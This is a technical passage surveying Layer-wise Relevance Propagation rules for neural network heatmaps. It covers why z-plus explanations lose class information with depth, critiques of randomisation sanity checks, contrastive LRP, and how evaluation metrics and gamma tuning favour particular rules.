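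Another layer on top would combine these explanations again with non-negative weights. The cone can therefore become narrower with each layer, but never wider. Sixt and colleagues turn this picture into a theorem. Let T_1, T_2, T_3 and so on be non-negative matrices of bounded size that approach a limit, with T_1 for the lowest layer. If no column of the limit is zero and no two of its columns are orthogonal, the product converges to a matrix of rank 1:

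T_1 T_2 T_3 … = c vᵀ

Multiplying this matrix by any vector r of relevances gives c (vᵀ r), which is the pattern c times a single number.

The proof uses the cosine of the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Adding a layer never lowers this cosine, and it cannot exceed 1, so it converges. If the limit were below 1, each further layer would raise the cosine by at least a fixed factor greater than 1, and the cosine would eventually exceed the limit. The limit must therefore be 1 unless the matrices have one of the excluded forms.

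The condition on orthogonal columns matters for convolutional layers. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal if their neurons send relevance to no common input. With filters that cover a single position, neurons at different positions never share an input, so the alignment happens separately at each position. With overlapping 3-by-3 filters, the alignment also spreads across the image, but more slowly than in fully connected layers.

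The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so it does not determine how much class information remains after 16. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating each filter as covering one position. When the matrices were non-negative, the columns of their product aligned exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications they were aligned to within floating-point precision. The same happened when half of the entries were zero.

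The random walk of Excitation Backprop gives a simple bound on the rate at which class information is lost. Walks that start from different classes gradually become harder to tell apart, because different neurons send them to the same inputs. The overlap of two columns is the sum, over all inputs, of the smaller of their two entries. If every pair of columns in a layer overlaps by at least o, z-plus multiplies the total absolute difference between two relevance distributions by at most 1 − o.

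In the small network, the overlap is 0.67, so the factor is one third. As fractions of the score, the relevances of the hidden neurons are (0, 1) for y and (0.25, 0.75) for y′, which differ by 0.25 in each entry. At the inputs they are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.75, 0.25), which differ by only 0.08.

### Tests on three networks

In 2020, Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. The small network classified images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. They used 200 validation images.

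The first test compared each image's heatmap for the correct class with its heatmap for a randomly chosen class, using structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. The methods that the theory predicts will converge scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

Sixt and colleagues also used a test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the heatmap changes. A heatmap that stays the same cannot depend on the replaced weights. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the z-plus heatmaps, so Sixt and colleagues also computed the similarity with the heatmap inverted and kept the higher score. The methods fell into the same two groups, and for one of them the similarity stayed close to 1 even after the randomisation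 had reached the convolutional layers.

In the most direct test, Sixt and colleagues filled the relevance vector of an upper layer with random numbers and propagated it down, without changing the classes or the weights. They did this with five random vectors per image and measured the cosine similarity of the results at every layer. For convolutional layers, they compared the vectors position by position.

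The z-plus rule was among the fastest to converge. Even in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, its median similarity exceeded 0.999999, much closer to 1 than the 0.99 of the small network, where the two explanations still differ visibly. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also reached at least 0.99, although its matrices contain negative entries. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the heatmaps were noisier. LRP-0 and DeepLIFT did not converge.

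DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but its rule for linear layers lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. To avoid convergence, a method therefore has to mix positive and negative relevance as it propagates them backward through the layers, not just produce both.

They did not test LRP-gamma, although Montavon and colleagues had introduced it the year before. Their composites used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule, with α = 1 or 2, in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, the heatmaps did change when the weights changed, but the random relevance vectors began to align as soon as they reached the convolutional layers. The upper layers could make a region of the heatmap stronger or weaker but could not bring out different details within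 it. Sixt and Landgraf describe this as scaling a fixed heatmap on a coarse grid, such as 8 by 8 cells if the last convolutional layer has that size.

The composites helped less on ResNet-50, where the alignment remained global. This is because ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7-by-7 grid, where a few 3-by-3 filters are enough to connect every position with every other.

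In the small network, LRP-0 at the output with z-plus below it gives (1, 1) for y and (3, 1) for y′. This lowers the similarity from 0.99 to 0.89. Replacing z-plus with the gamma rule (γ = 0.25) in the hidden layer lowers it further, to 0.28.

Sixt and colleagues explain that few users had noticed the problem because images in the usual datasets mostly contain one object, so a heatmap that marks whatever is in the foreground looks right. They also accept that the problem may not affect some applications. For example, local low-level features may be enough to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan.

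### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, dispute what the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues can show. They start from a contradiction between two kinds of evaluation. LRP and Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, do badly on the randomisation test. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-ranked regions of each of 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

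Part of the explanation is the similarity score. For two heatmaps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Uncorrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which makes the score very low. A method that ignored the network and returned new random pixels every time would therefore pass the test with an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so gradient-based methods gain an advantage that has nothing to do with their quality. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference.

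They also argue that randomisation leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part and g is the part whose weights are randomised. If φ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output respond to it, so a faithful heatmap must leave that pixel blank before and after randomisation.

Skip connections preserve even more of a network's logits and heatmap when a layer is randomised. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34 and found that the logits before and after were strongly correlated. The heatmap also barely changed, because most of the relevance passed through the skip connection.

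Large activations also tend to remain important. Suppose that the activations in one set are at least ten times as large as those in another set with the same number of activations, and that a neuron above them has random weights with mean zero. If the large activations make a positive total contribution, the small ones match it with a probability of at most 3%. This limit rises with the number of small activations, reaching 25% when there are 100 for every large one.

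One of their illustrations does use LRP-gamma. They randomised VGG-16 above layer 12 and explained the true class with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-gamma in the convolutional ones, with γ decreasing from 1 to 0.01. For five sets of random weights, the outline of a fish and the features of a face kept their relevance, while a lake and a lawn stayed irrelevant. They judged this by eye on a few images, so it doesn't show how much class information LRP-gamma retains.

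Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass. This seems right, so we can infer little about quality from the scores between 0.4 and 0.8 in the experiments of Sixt and colleagues. The objection to z-plus remains. The shared lower layers explain why two classes have irrelevant pixels in common, but not why the relevant pixels should have the same pattern. The outputs y and y′ share all their hidden neurons and involve no noise, but they respond to different inputs, and z-plus still explains them almost identically. The test with random relevance vectors also does not depend on SSIM or random weights.

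*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* attributes the low sensitivity of the alpha-beta rule to its bounds not depending on the weights. But the heatmaps of two classes could satisfy these bounds on size and still have completely different patterns, so the bounds cannot explain why the patterns agree.

### The right object for the wrong answer

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, provide evidence that appears to favour z-plus. They explained a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, and checked whether the relevance fell on the object each question was about. The z-plus rule in every hidden layer did best. According to Sixt and Landgraf, Arras et al. suggested that the loss of class information might become dominant only in networks with very many layers. The result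 for the six-layer CIFAR-10 network counts against this.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a network of their own, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. They compared 1,000 z-plus heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and with heatmaps for a different question about the same picture. The relevance moved to other regions when the question changed, but the heatmap did not visibly change when only the answer did. Pixels that changed by almost the full range of the heatmap were about ten times as common when the question changed than when the answer did.

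The network's design explains the difference. It forms all 4,096 pairs of positions in an 8-by-8 feature map and attaches a summary of the question to each pair. Because the question enters below the fully connected layers, it changes their activations, and z-plus uses those activations. The answer depends on the last layer, where z-plus has the least influence on the pattern. Sixt and Landgraf warn that if someone retrained only the final layers so that the network output "sphere" for every cube, the heatmap would not reveal the change.

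Some similarity is reasonable in this test, because the evidence for "cube" and for "sphere" lies on the same object. But this also limits what the benchmark can show, because a heatmap that marks the right object can get an excellent score without containing any information about why the network chose its answer.

### Subtracting the explanations of other classes

If most of a heatmap is common to all classes, one remedy is to subtract the common part. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, proposed this after finding that z-plus heatmaps were almost the same for a network's three highest-scoring classes, and even for ten randomly chosen ones. Their contrastive LRP computes

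R_contrast = max(0, R − R_other)

for every pixel, where R explains the class of interest and R_other explains its opposite. In one version, they spread the class score equally over all the other classes and propagate it from there. In the other version, they keep the class but reverse the signs of its weights in the last layer. Both explanations start from the same total, so they need no rescaling before the subtraction.

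The spreading version is easy to apply to the small network, where y′ is the only other class. To explain y under z-plus, one subtracts the explanation of y′, scaled to a total of 2, from that of y:

(1.33, 0.67) − (1.5, 0.5) = (−0.17, 0.17)

Setting the negative value to zero leaves (0, 0.17). The same calculation for y′ gives (0.33, 0). The contrast assigns x_2 to y and x_1 to y′, as the gradient does, but only 8% of each score remains.

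Gu and colleagues found that in photographs with both zebras and elephants, ordinary z-plus heatmaps marked both animals whichever class they explained, while contrastive heatmaps marked only the animal of that class. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, they also replaced a 9-by-9 patch around the most relevant pixel with average values and measured the drop in the activation for the correct class. On AlexNet, the average drop rose from 0.16 with the ordinary version to 0.21 and 0.20 with the two contrastive versions. On VGG-16, it rose only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.38 and 0.39, and Guided Backpropagation did better with 0.45.

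In the small network, both hidden neurons are active for y and for y′, but LRP-0 still gives explanations at right angles to each other. Whether the explanations differ must therefore depend on how the rule treats negative contributions. This supports Sixt and colleagues, who reject Gu and colleagues' view that the original heatmaps are similar because the ReLUs and max-pooling layers select the same neurons for every class.

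Subtracting heatmaps also does not stop the loss of class information. With the shares fixed, LRP is linear in the relevance at the output, so subtracting two heatmaps is the same as starting with 2 at y and −2 at y′. The difference shrinks in each layer by the same factor as before, and rescaling the result only makes the remainder visible. In a deep network, this remainder may also approach a fixed pattern. Zhang and colleagues had earlier added a contrastive step to the last layer of Excitation Backprop, but Sixt and colleagues expect the resulting heatmaps to become insensitive to the class again in networks with more fully connected layers.

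The result also depends on which classes one subtracts. In a three-class example from *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), the penalties from two classes cancel the relevance of a hidden neuron, and the remaining relevance ends up on the wrong input.

### Convergence at finite gamma

Since LRP-gamma has negative entries for every finite γ, the theorem does not apply to it. This does not mean that it preserves class information. Its column for an active neuron k differs from the z-plus column by β_k in total on the positive inputs and by β_k on the negative ones, and β_k is below 1/γ. If the z-plus columns of a layer overlap by at least o, LRP-gamma therefore multiplies the difference between two relevance distributions by less than

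1 − o + 2/γ

The difference is certain to shrink if γ is larger than 2/o, so for γ = 100 an overlap o of 0.02 is enough. The large values of γ that make averaged heatmaps settle quickly can therefore also make the heatmaps of different classes alike.

For smaller values, this limit is too loose to show whether the difference between classes shrinks, but we can calculate the exact factor for the hidden layer of the small network. It is 0.33 for z-plus, 0.67 for γ = 1, 1 for γ = 0.25 and 1.33 for LRP-0. So the difference still shrinks at γ = 1, but more slowly than with z-plus.

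One can choose weights so that ten successive layers all have this matrix. With γ = 1, the explanations for the two top neurons are then (1.98, −0.98) and (1.97, −0.97), which are almost identical despite containing plenty of negative relevance. With γ = 0.25, they are (7.67, −6.67) and (6.67, −5.67). The difference between them remains, but their common part has grown so much that their cosine similarity exceeds 0.999. Even LRP-0 aligns the explanations in this chain, because repeatedly multiplying by one matrix usually favours a single direction. The theorem's assumption that the matrices approach a limit is therefore strong. In trained networks the layers differ, and the practical question is how quickly each rule aligns the explanations.

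The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 converged on both large networks, which gives some indication of how LRP-gamma would behave. With γ of at least 1, LRP-gamma always sends less negative relevance than this rule, so it is closer to z-plus at every active neuron with contributions of both signs and would probably converge too if used in every layer. With γ = 0.25, LRP-gamma sends more negative relevance than the alpha-beta rule only at neurons where N_k exceeds 0.625 P_k, so whether it preserves the class depends on how many such neurons a network has. The random-vector test of Sixt and colleagues could measure the effect directly for each value of γ.

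## Measured effects of the rule on explanation quality

Class sensitivity is only one property people want from a heatmap, and a rule that preserves it may do badly on another. Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a trained image classifier, so researchers measure quality indirectly. They remove the highest-ranked pixels, check how much relevance falls on the labelled object, plant a known signal in artificial data, or change the input slightly and see whether the heatmap changes too. All of these measures have weaknesses, some of which favour particular rules.

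### Removing the highest-ranked features

The usual test of faithfulness is pixel-flipping, or region perturbation if it works on whole patches. It replaces features one after another, starting with the most relevant, and records the class score after each step. The faster the score falls, the better the heatmap. Pahde and colleagues reduce the resulting curve to one number, the area over the perturbation curve:

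AoPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σ_k (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), for k from 0 to L

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k of the L steps. Other researchers report the area under the curve, for which lower values are better.

In the small network at x = (2, 1), the output y starts at 2. LRP-gamma with γ below 0.78 ranks x_2 first. Setting x_2 to zero lowers y to 0, where it stays, so the AoPC is (0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.33. With a larger γ, x_1 comes first, y falls to 1 and then to 0, and the AoPC is 1. A small γ therefore scores higher, as it would in a comparison with the Shapley values. But the AoPC test uses only the order of the inputs, so γ = 0 and γ = 0.77 get the same score, although x_1 receives no relevance at γ = 0 and almost half at γ = 0.77.

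The replacement value can affect the AoPC more than the rule does. If we replace the removed inputs with 1 instead of 0, y stays at 2, so the AoPC is zero for every removal order.

Tests that remove parts of an image replace them with black or grey patches, random values, blurring, or inpainting, which fills a gap from the pixels around it. Photographs with black squares are rare in a classifier's training data, so its score may fall because of the square and not because of the lost evidence. Inpainting may restore what the test meant to remove, for example by filling a gap in a zebra's coat with more coat.

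Bermúdez Schettino (2022), in *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, tried filling removed patches of the castle photograph with random values and with inpainting. Removing the least relevant patches first should leave the score almost unchanged until late in the test. This happened with inpainting, but the curves did not have the expected shapes with random values.

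*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports removal curves for ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and SwinV2-Tiny, with 1,000 ImageNet images for each. Faithfulness deteriorated when β was too high in the alpha-beta rule and when γ was too low in LRP-gamma. For a picture of a tricycle on SwinV2-Tiny, the paper gives γ = 10 as an example of a value that is too low and γ = 1,000 as an appropriate one. Both are far higher than the 0.25 used in composites for VGG-16.

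The architecture probably accounts for much of this gap. SwinV2-Tiny and EfficientNet-V2-S have no ReLUs, so the denominator (1 + γ) P_k − N_k can be zero when N_k / P_k equals 1 + γ. That ratio is 1.25 for γ = 0.25, but 1,001 for γ = 1,000. ResNet-50 does have ReLUs, but it adds the output of each block's last convolution to the skip connection before the next ReLU. That output can be negative and still hold relevance, so the denominator can be zero there too. The paper's definition of the rule also leaves out the bias, so the denominator can be zero even at neurons followed directly by a ReLU. The curves are good evidence about LRP-gamma under these conditions, but they don't show that 0.25 is too low for a VGG network with the bias included.

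### Relevance on the labelled object

A second measure uses the boxes that people have drawn around the objects in some image collections. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, used it to test whether composites are better than a single rule, which until then people had mostly judged by eye. They computed

μ = R_in / R_tot

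where R_in is the positive relevance inside the box and R_tot is the positive relevance in the whole image. A box that fills most of the image makes a high μ easy to reach. They therefore also report μ_w, which is μ multiplied by the area of the image and divided by the area of the box. If a box covers a tenth of the image and contains 30% of the relevance, μ_w is 3. Spreading relevance evenly over the image gives 1.

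The study explained the predictions of VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, and those of CaffeNet, a shallower network, on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC, where one picture often shows objects of several classes. Its composites used LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, so it did not test LRP-gamma.

| Method | Pascal VOC, μ | Pascal VOC, μ_w | ImageNet, μ | ImageNet, μ_w |
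|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 0.48 | 2.13 | 0.63 | 1.35 |
| z-plus in every layer | 0.40 | 1.49 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| Composite with z-plus | 0.54 | 2.66 | 0.69 | 1.70 |
| Composite with α = 2, β = 1 and the flat rule at the pixels | 0.53 | 2.72 | 0.71 | 1.90 |

Composites clearly outperform the other methods on Pascal VOC. Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that this holds generally, but on ImageNet the composite with z-plus has a slightly lower μ than z-plus alone and leads only when small objects get extra weight. Guided Backpropagation also reached a μ of 0.71 on ImageNet, although its heatmaps hardly depended on the class in the paper's examples.

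The z-plus rule scores higher than LRP-0 on ImageNet but lower on Pascal VOC. LRP-0 does better on CaffeNet because shattered gradients are less of a problem in a shallower network. The z-plus rule tends to mark every object in the picture, which lowers its score considerably on Pascal VOC. Each ImageNet picture has only one labelled class, so a heatmap that marks whatever is in the foreground scores well. These networks are old and the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the reversal shows how much a ranking of rules can depend on the pictures.

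The measure assumes that the classifier relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by painting over either the object or everything else with average colours. Covering the object lowered the class score more, especially for small objects. This justifies the assumption on average, but not for each image. For example, a faithful heatmap for the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag should have a low μ.

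The choice to count only positive relevance in μ also affects how the rules compare. Suppose that, for the neuron with contributions 3, 2 and −4, the first input lies on the object and the other two lie in the background. LRP-0, LRP-gamma, the alpha-beta rule and z-plus all divide the positive relevance in the ratio 3 to 2, so they all give a μ of 0.6. If we counted absolute relevance instead, the object's share would be 0.33 under LRP-0, 0.37 under LRP-gamma with γ = 0.25, and 0.6 under z-plus. A rule therefore scores lower on a measure based on absolute values if it shows evidence against the class in the background, even when that evidence is real.

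### Questions about artificial pictures

In artificial pictures, the experimenter controls which objects matter. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark has 10,000 pictures of simple shapes, with about 40,000 questions on single objects and 100,000 on relations between objects. For each question, a mask marks the objects needed to answer it. In the original study, using the z-plus rule in every hidden layer gave the best results.

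Pahde and colleagues tested two versions of this approach on the same benchmark: Excitation Backprop, which is z-plus in every layer, and z-plus with the z^B rule at the pixels. They measured rank accuracy, the fraction of a K-pixel mask that the K highest-ranked pixels cover, and mass accuracy, the share of all relevance that falls inside the mask. The table gives their results after merging the batch normalisation.

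| Rule | Simple questions, rank | Simple questions, mass | Complex questions, rank | Complex questions, mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-plus in every layer | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| z-plus with z^B at the pixels | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Changing the rule only in the lowest (pixel) layer raised mass accuracy by 0.13 on simple questions, which is as large as many of the differences between rules that researchers discuss. Comparing two methods that differ in both this layer and the hidden layers therefore gives little evidence about the effect of the hidden-layer rules.

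Pahde and colleagues also compared each heatmap with the one for a different, randomly chosen answer. The similarity was 0.99 or 1.00 for both methods and both kinds of question. A heatmap can therefore reach a mass accuracy of 0.83 while hardly depending on the answer, which agrees with Sixt and Landgraf's experimental results.

The benchmark's handling of colour may also help rules that produce no negative relevance. A heatmap has three values per pixel, one for each colour channel, which must be combined into one number to compute the score. Pahde and colleagues followed the benchmark in setting negative values to zero, squaring the rest and adding them up. If the channels of a background pixel hold 3, 2 and −4, their plain sum is 1, but this formula gives 9 + 4 = 13. A pixel with the values 1, 0 and 0 counts as 1 under both methods. Background pixels in which large values cancel therefore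 count heavily against a rule such as LRP-0. With z-plus, no values cancel if the rule starts from a positive score. For the ImageNet pictures, Pahde and colleagues used the plain sum of the channels.

### Planted signals in graph networks

The most direct recent comparison of LRP-gamma with other rules comes from biology. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) investigated which explanation methods find disease-related genes in networks of interacting proteins. They used graph neural networks, in which each node repeatedly combines its features with those of its neighbours. Before turning to real data, they trained these networks on artificial graphs with a planted signal.

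Each graph had 8 to 12 nodes, and each node held one number drawn from random noise around zero. The experimenters raised the values of certain signal nodes in one class of graphs and lowered them in the other. The signal nodes formed one of four patterns. A "needle" is a single node, a "hub" is a node with all its neighbours, a "pathway" is a connected group of five nodes, and a "cascade" is a chain of five nodes with growing signal. Each pattern had 300 graphs, divided into training, validation and test sets. The experimenters applied all the rules to the same trained network, which had three graph layers with ReLUs.

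The table shows the average share of absolute relevance on the signal nodes.

| Rule | Hub | Pathway | Cascade | Needle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| LRP-gamma | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| LRP-alpha-beta | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| z-plus | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

An even spread would give 0.42 for the pathway and the cascade, so z-plus is not far above chance there. LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma ranked a signal node first in every hub, pathway and cascade graph, while the other two rules did so in 60% to 64% of them.

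This result looks like the reverse of CLEVR-XAI, where z-plus did best, but much of the difference probably comes from the input layer. The z-plus rule in this study sets negative inputs to zero. In about half of the graphs the signal nodes have negative values, so they cannot receive any relevance. A rule that finds the signal when it is positive and usually misses it otherwise would have a success rate of roughly the observed 60%. The alpha-beta rule, as Higgins and colleagues describe it, separates contributions by sign without dropping any inputs, so its low rate must have another cause unless the program also set negative inputs to zero for that rule.

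LRP-gamma and LRP-epsilon differ by at most 0.02 on the three larger patterns. A network with three graph layers has little gradient noise for LRP-gamma to remove, so this result gives no reason to expect a similarly small difference in a deep image classifier.

The needle results show the main weakness of planted signals, which is that the experimenter knows where the signal is but not whether the network uses it. If the network relies on other nodes, a faithful explanation should mark those. Higgins and colleagues conclude that none of the rules reliably finds a signal in a single node, but the network in this comparison classified only 80% of the needle graphs correctly, so it had not fully learned to use that node. In another experiment in the same study, where the network classified all test graphs correctly, LRP-epsilon placed 65% of the relevance on the needle instead of 16%.

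### Robustness and conflicting scores

Robustness metrics measure how much a heatmap changes when the input changes slightly. A common one, average sensitivity, applies many small random changes to the input and averages the resulting differences between heatmaps. In the small network, LRP-gamma would score better than LRP-0 near the threshold of h_1, where the LRP-0 explanation jumps. However, the slope of y with respect to x_1 also jumps there, from 0 to 1 as h_1 switches off, so the stable explanation hides a real change in how the network responds to x_1.

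The rule that scores best on the same heatmaps usually depends on the measure. The next table gives the ImageNet results of Pahde and colleagues for VGG-16 after merging the batch normalisation. The composites use LRP-epsilon in the fully connected layers. Sparseness is the Gini index of the heatmap, which is high when a few pixels hold most of the relevance.

| Measure | Better if | z-plus in every layer | Composite, α = 2, β = 1 | Composite, z-plus |
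|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal (AoPC) | higher | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Rank accuracy | higher | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Mass accuracy | higher | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Sparseness | higher | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Average sensitivity | lower | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Similarity to another class | lower | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Of the three methods, the composite with α = 2 and β = 1 puts the largest share of its relevance on the object but the smallest share of its highest-ranked pixels. It seems to assign very large values to a few pixels on the object and scatter smaller values outside it. Using z-plus in every layer gives the most robust heatmaps, but they are the same for different classes. The three methods perform almost equally on the removal test, which many papers treat as the main measure of quality.

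The AoPC differences are also small compared with the differences between networks. For the composite with z-plus, the AoPC is 0.39 on VGG-16 and 0.30 on ResNet-18. AoPC also depends on how quickly blurring parts of the picture lowers a network's score, so the lower value on ResNet-18 does not mean that its explanations are worse. AoPC values are comparable only for the same network and the same way of removing pixels.

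Results can depend heavily on the set-up, even when the network and the measure are fixed. The stability test in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* compared averages over noisy copies of an image. For EfficientNet-V2-S with γ = 100 and 50 copies, the September 2025 version reports that the distance for gradient times input was 904 times the distance for LRP-gamma, while the 2026 supplement reports a ratio of 0.1. Both versions define the rule the same way, so the change must come from the program or from details of the experiment. The later figure fits the theory better, since this network has no ReLUs.

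### Searches for the best gamma

Several researchers have searched for the best γ. Maeß and colleagues describe the choice as a compromise between stability and sensitivity to the class. For one image, they compute the heatmaps of all classes, scale each so that it adds up to 1, and place them side by side as the columns of a matrix. With σ_1, σ_2 and so on for the singular values of this matrix, starting with the largest, they measure stability by 1/σ_1 and sensitivity by the root of the sum of all the squares. Their stability-sensitivity metric is the product:

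SSM = √(σ_1² + σ_2² + …) / σ_1

If all classes have the same heatmap, only σ_1 is nonzero and the SSM has its minimum value of 1. For the outputs y and y′ of the small network at (2, 1), the SSM falls from 1.41 at γ = 0 to 1.15 at γ = 0.25, 1.03 at γ = 1 and 1.00 under z-plus. The best choice here is γ = 0, because such a shallow network has no noise to suppress.

Maeß and colleagues used VGG-16, with LRP-gamma in the first three blocks of layers and the z^B rule at the pixels, and a digit classifier with six convolutional layers, with LRP-gamma everywhere except in the last layer. They tried 11 values of γ on the first network and 80 on the second, with 100 images each. Besides the SSM, they ran a removal test that stops after 5% of the features, with inpainting, and computed the entropy of each heatmap:

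H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i, with p_i = |R_i| / Σ_i |R_i|

A low entropy means that the relevance is concentrated on few pixels.

Bermúdez Schettino tested 16 values each of γ and ε in Montavon's composite for VGG-16, using 50 photographs of axolotls. The evaluation was a removal test that inpainted patches of 8 by 8 pixels, once starting with the most relevant patches and once with the least relevant. The table lists the best γ according to each measure.

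| Study and network | SSM | Entropy | Removal, most relevant first | Removal, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maeß and colleagues, VGG-16 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Maeß and colleagues, digits | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.07 | – |
| Bermúdez Schettino, VGG-16 | – | – | 0.27 | 0.14 |

For VGG-16, both tests that remove the most relevant features first suggest a gamma near the customary 0.25. This agreement is encouraging because the two studies used different images and composites, although both filled the gaps with the same inpainting algorithm.

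The best γ is smaller when the least relevant patches are removed first. This is plausible, because this order tests whether a heatmap identifies evidence against the class, and a large γ suppresses that evidence. However, the thesis is inconsistent about the best value for this order, giving zero in its text and 0.14 in its figure of the best heatmaps.

On VGG-16, the γ that scores best on the SSM is much smaller than the one that scores best in the removal test. Maeß and colleagues use the heatmap for γ = 0.3, the best value in the removal test, as their example of one that is stable but may fail to distinguish between classes. The removal test measures the score of only one class, so if a heatmap marks the whole foreground, removing those pixels will lower the correct class's score whether or not the heatmap would look different for another class.

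The SSM has its own flaw, because it divides every heatmap by its total, which for a conserving rule is the logit. A class with a logit close to zero can therefore get a column large enough to dominate σ_1. Ten orthogonal heatmaps of equal length have an SSM of 3.16. Making one ten times as long lowers the SSM to 1.04, although the patterns are as different as before. With 1,000 classes the SSM could in principle reach 31.6, but the best value that Maeß and colleagues report for LRP-gamma on VGG-16 is 1.24. Some of this gap may come from the scaling rather than from similarity between heatmaps.

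Entropy can also be a misleading measure of heatmap quality. SmoothGrad with very little smoothing gives noisy heatmaps, but Maeß and colleagues found that these heatmaps had low entropy because the noise on a few pixels was so strong that the rest were negligible.

Using a single γ for many layers also hides differences between depths. Pahde and colleagues divided VGG-13 into four groups: the first three convolutional layers, the next four, the last three and the fully connected layers. They tried γ = 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10 for each group and ran all 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations with and without merging the batch normalisation.

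Robustness depended mainly on γ in the lowest three layers, while the similarity between heatmaps of different classes depended mostly on γ in the fully connected layers. High γ in the lowest layers also seemed to improve faithfulness, localisation and sparseness. These results fit the reasoning behind composites, in which LRP-0 near the output keeps the heatmap specific to the class and LRP-gamma near the pixels reduces noise. They are better evidence for that reasoning than comparisons of ready-made composites, because only γ changes.

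The plotted results are averages over all settings of the other groups, so they can't show whether the best γ in one group depends on the values in the others. Merging the batch normalisation considerably changed the most faithful γ for the lowest layers. A value tuned on one version of a network may therefore be wrong for another version that computes the same function.

### Tuning an explanation to its measure

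In the digit experiment of Maeß and colleagues, LRP-gamma has an area under the removal curve of 3.53, where lower is better. This is close to the 3.49 of sampled Shapley values, a much slower method, and below the 4.58 of integrated gradients. The LRP-gamma score comes from the best of 80 values of γ, chosen on the same 100 images that produced the score, while the Shapley method had no parameter to tune. Reporting the best score from so many settings makes a method look better than it is. On VGG-16, LRP-gamma with the best of 11 values of γ scored 4.81, the same as SmoothGrad with the best of four noise levels.

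In the thesis, Bermúdez Schettino also chose the best of 256 parameter combinations for each composite using 50 axolotl photographs, without checking the choice on other images. The best area was 243 for Montavon's composite and 251 for a composite that uses LRP-gamma with values that decrease towards the output. Bermúdez Schettino found the visible differences between the winning heatmaps negligible. The best ε was 1, the largest value in the search, so the optimum may lie outside the range tested. These results provide no evidence that the exact winning values would carry over to other classes.

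Choosing γ on one set of images and scoring it on another would avoid rewarding a value that did well by chance, but it would not correct a bias in the measure. If the removal test does not penalize heatmaps that ignore the class, it will not penalize them on new images either. A second measure that was not used to choose γ is a better check. Comparing the heatmaps of two classes, for example, takes only one more backward pass.

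One can also tune LRP to match another explanation method instead of optimizing a quality score. Pahde and colleagues suggest searching for settings that imitate slower methods such as Shapley values. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) evaluates LRP by how closely it matches the effect of leaving out one input at a time. Such comparisons make the standard explicit, but their results depend on the baseline that replaces the missing features. LRP may also match the other method on some inputs but not on others, as the Shapley values of the small network showed.

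## Inputs and activations that can be negative

Most of the results on LRP-gamma so far assume ReLU networks, in which activations are never negative and neurons with a negative pre-activation have no relevance. Many networks do not meet these conditions. Researchers usually standardise tabular data, which puts roughly half of the values below zero. A regression network can predict a negative number. In transformers, many linear layers receive both positive and negative values.

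### Boosting weights or boosting contributions

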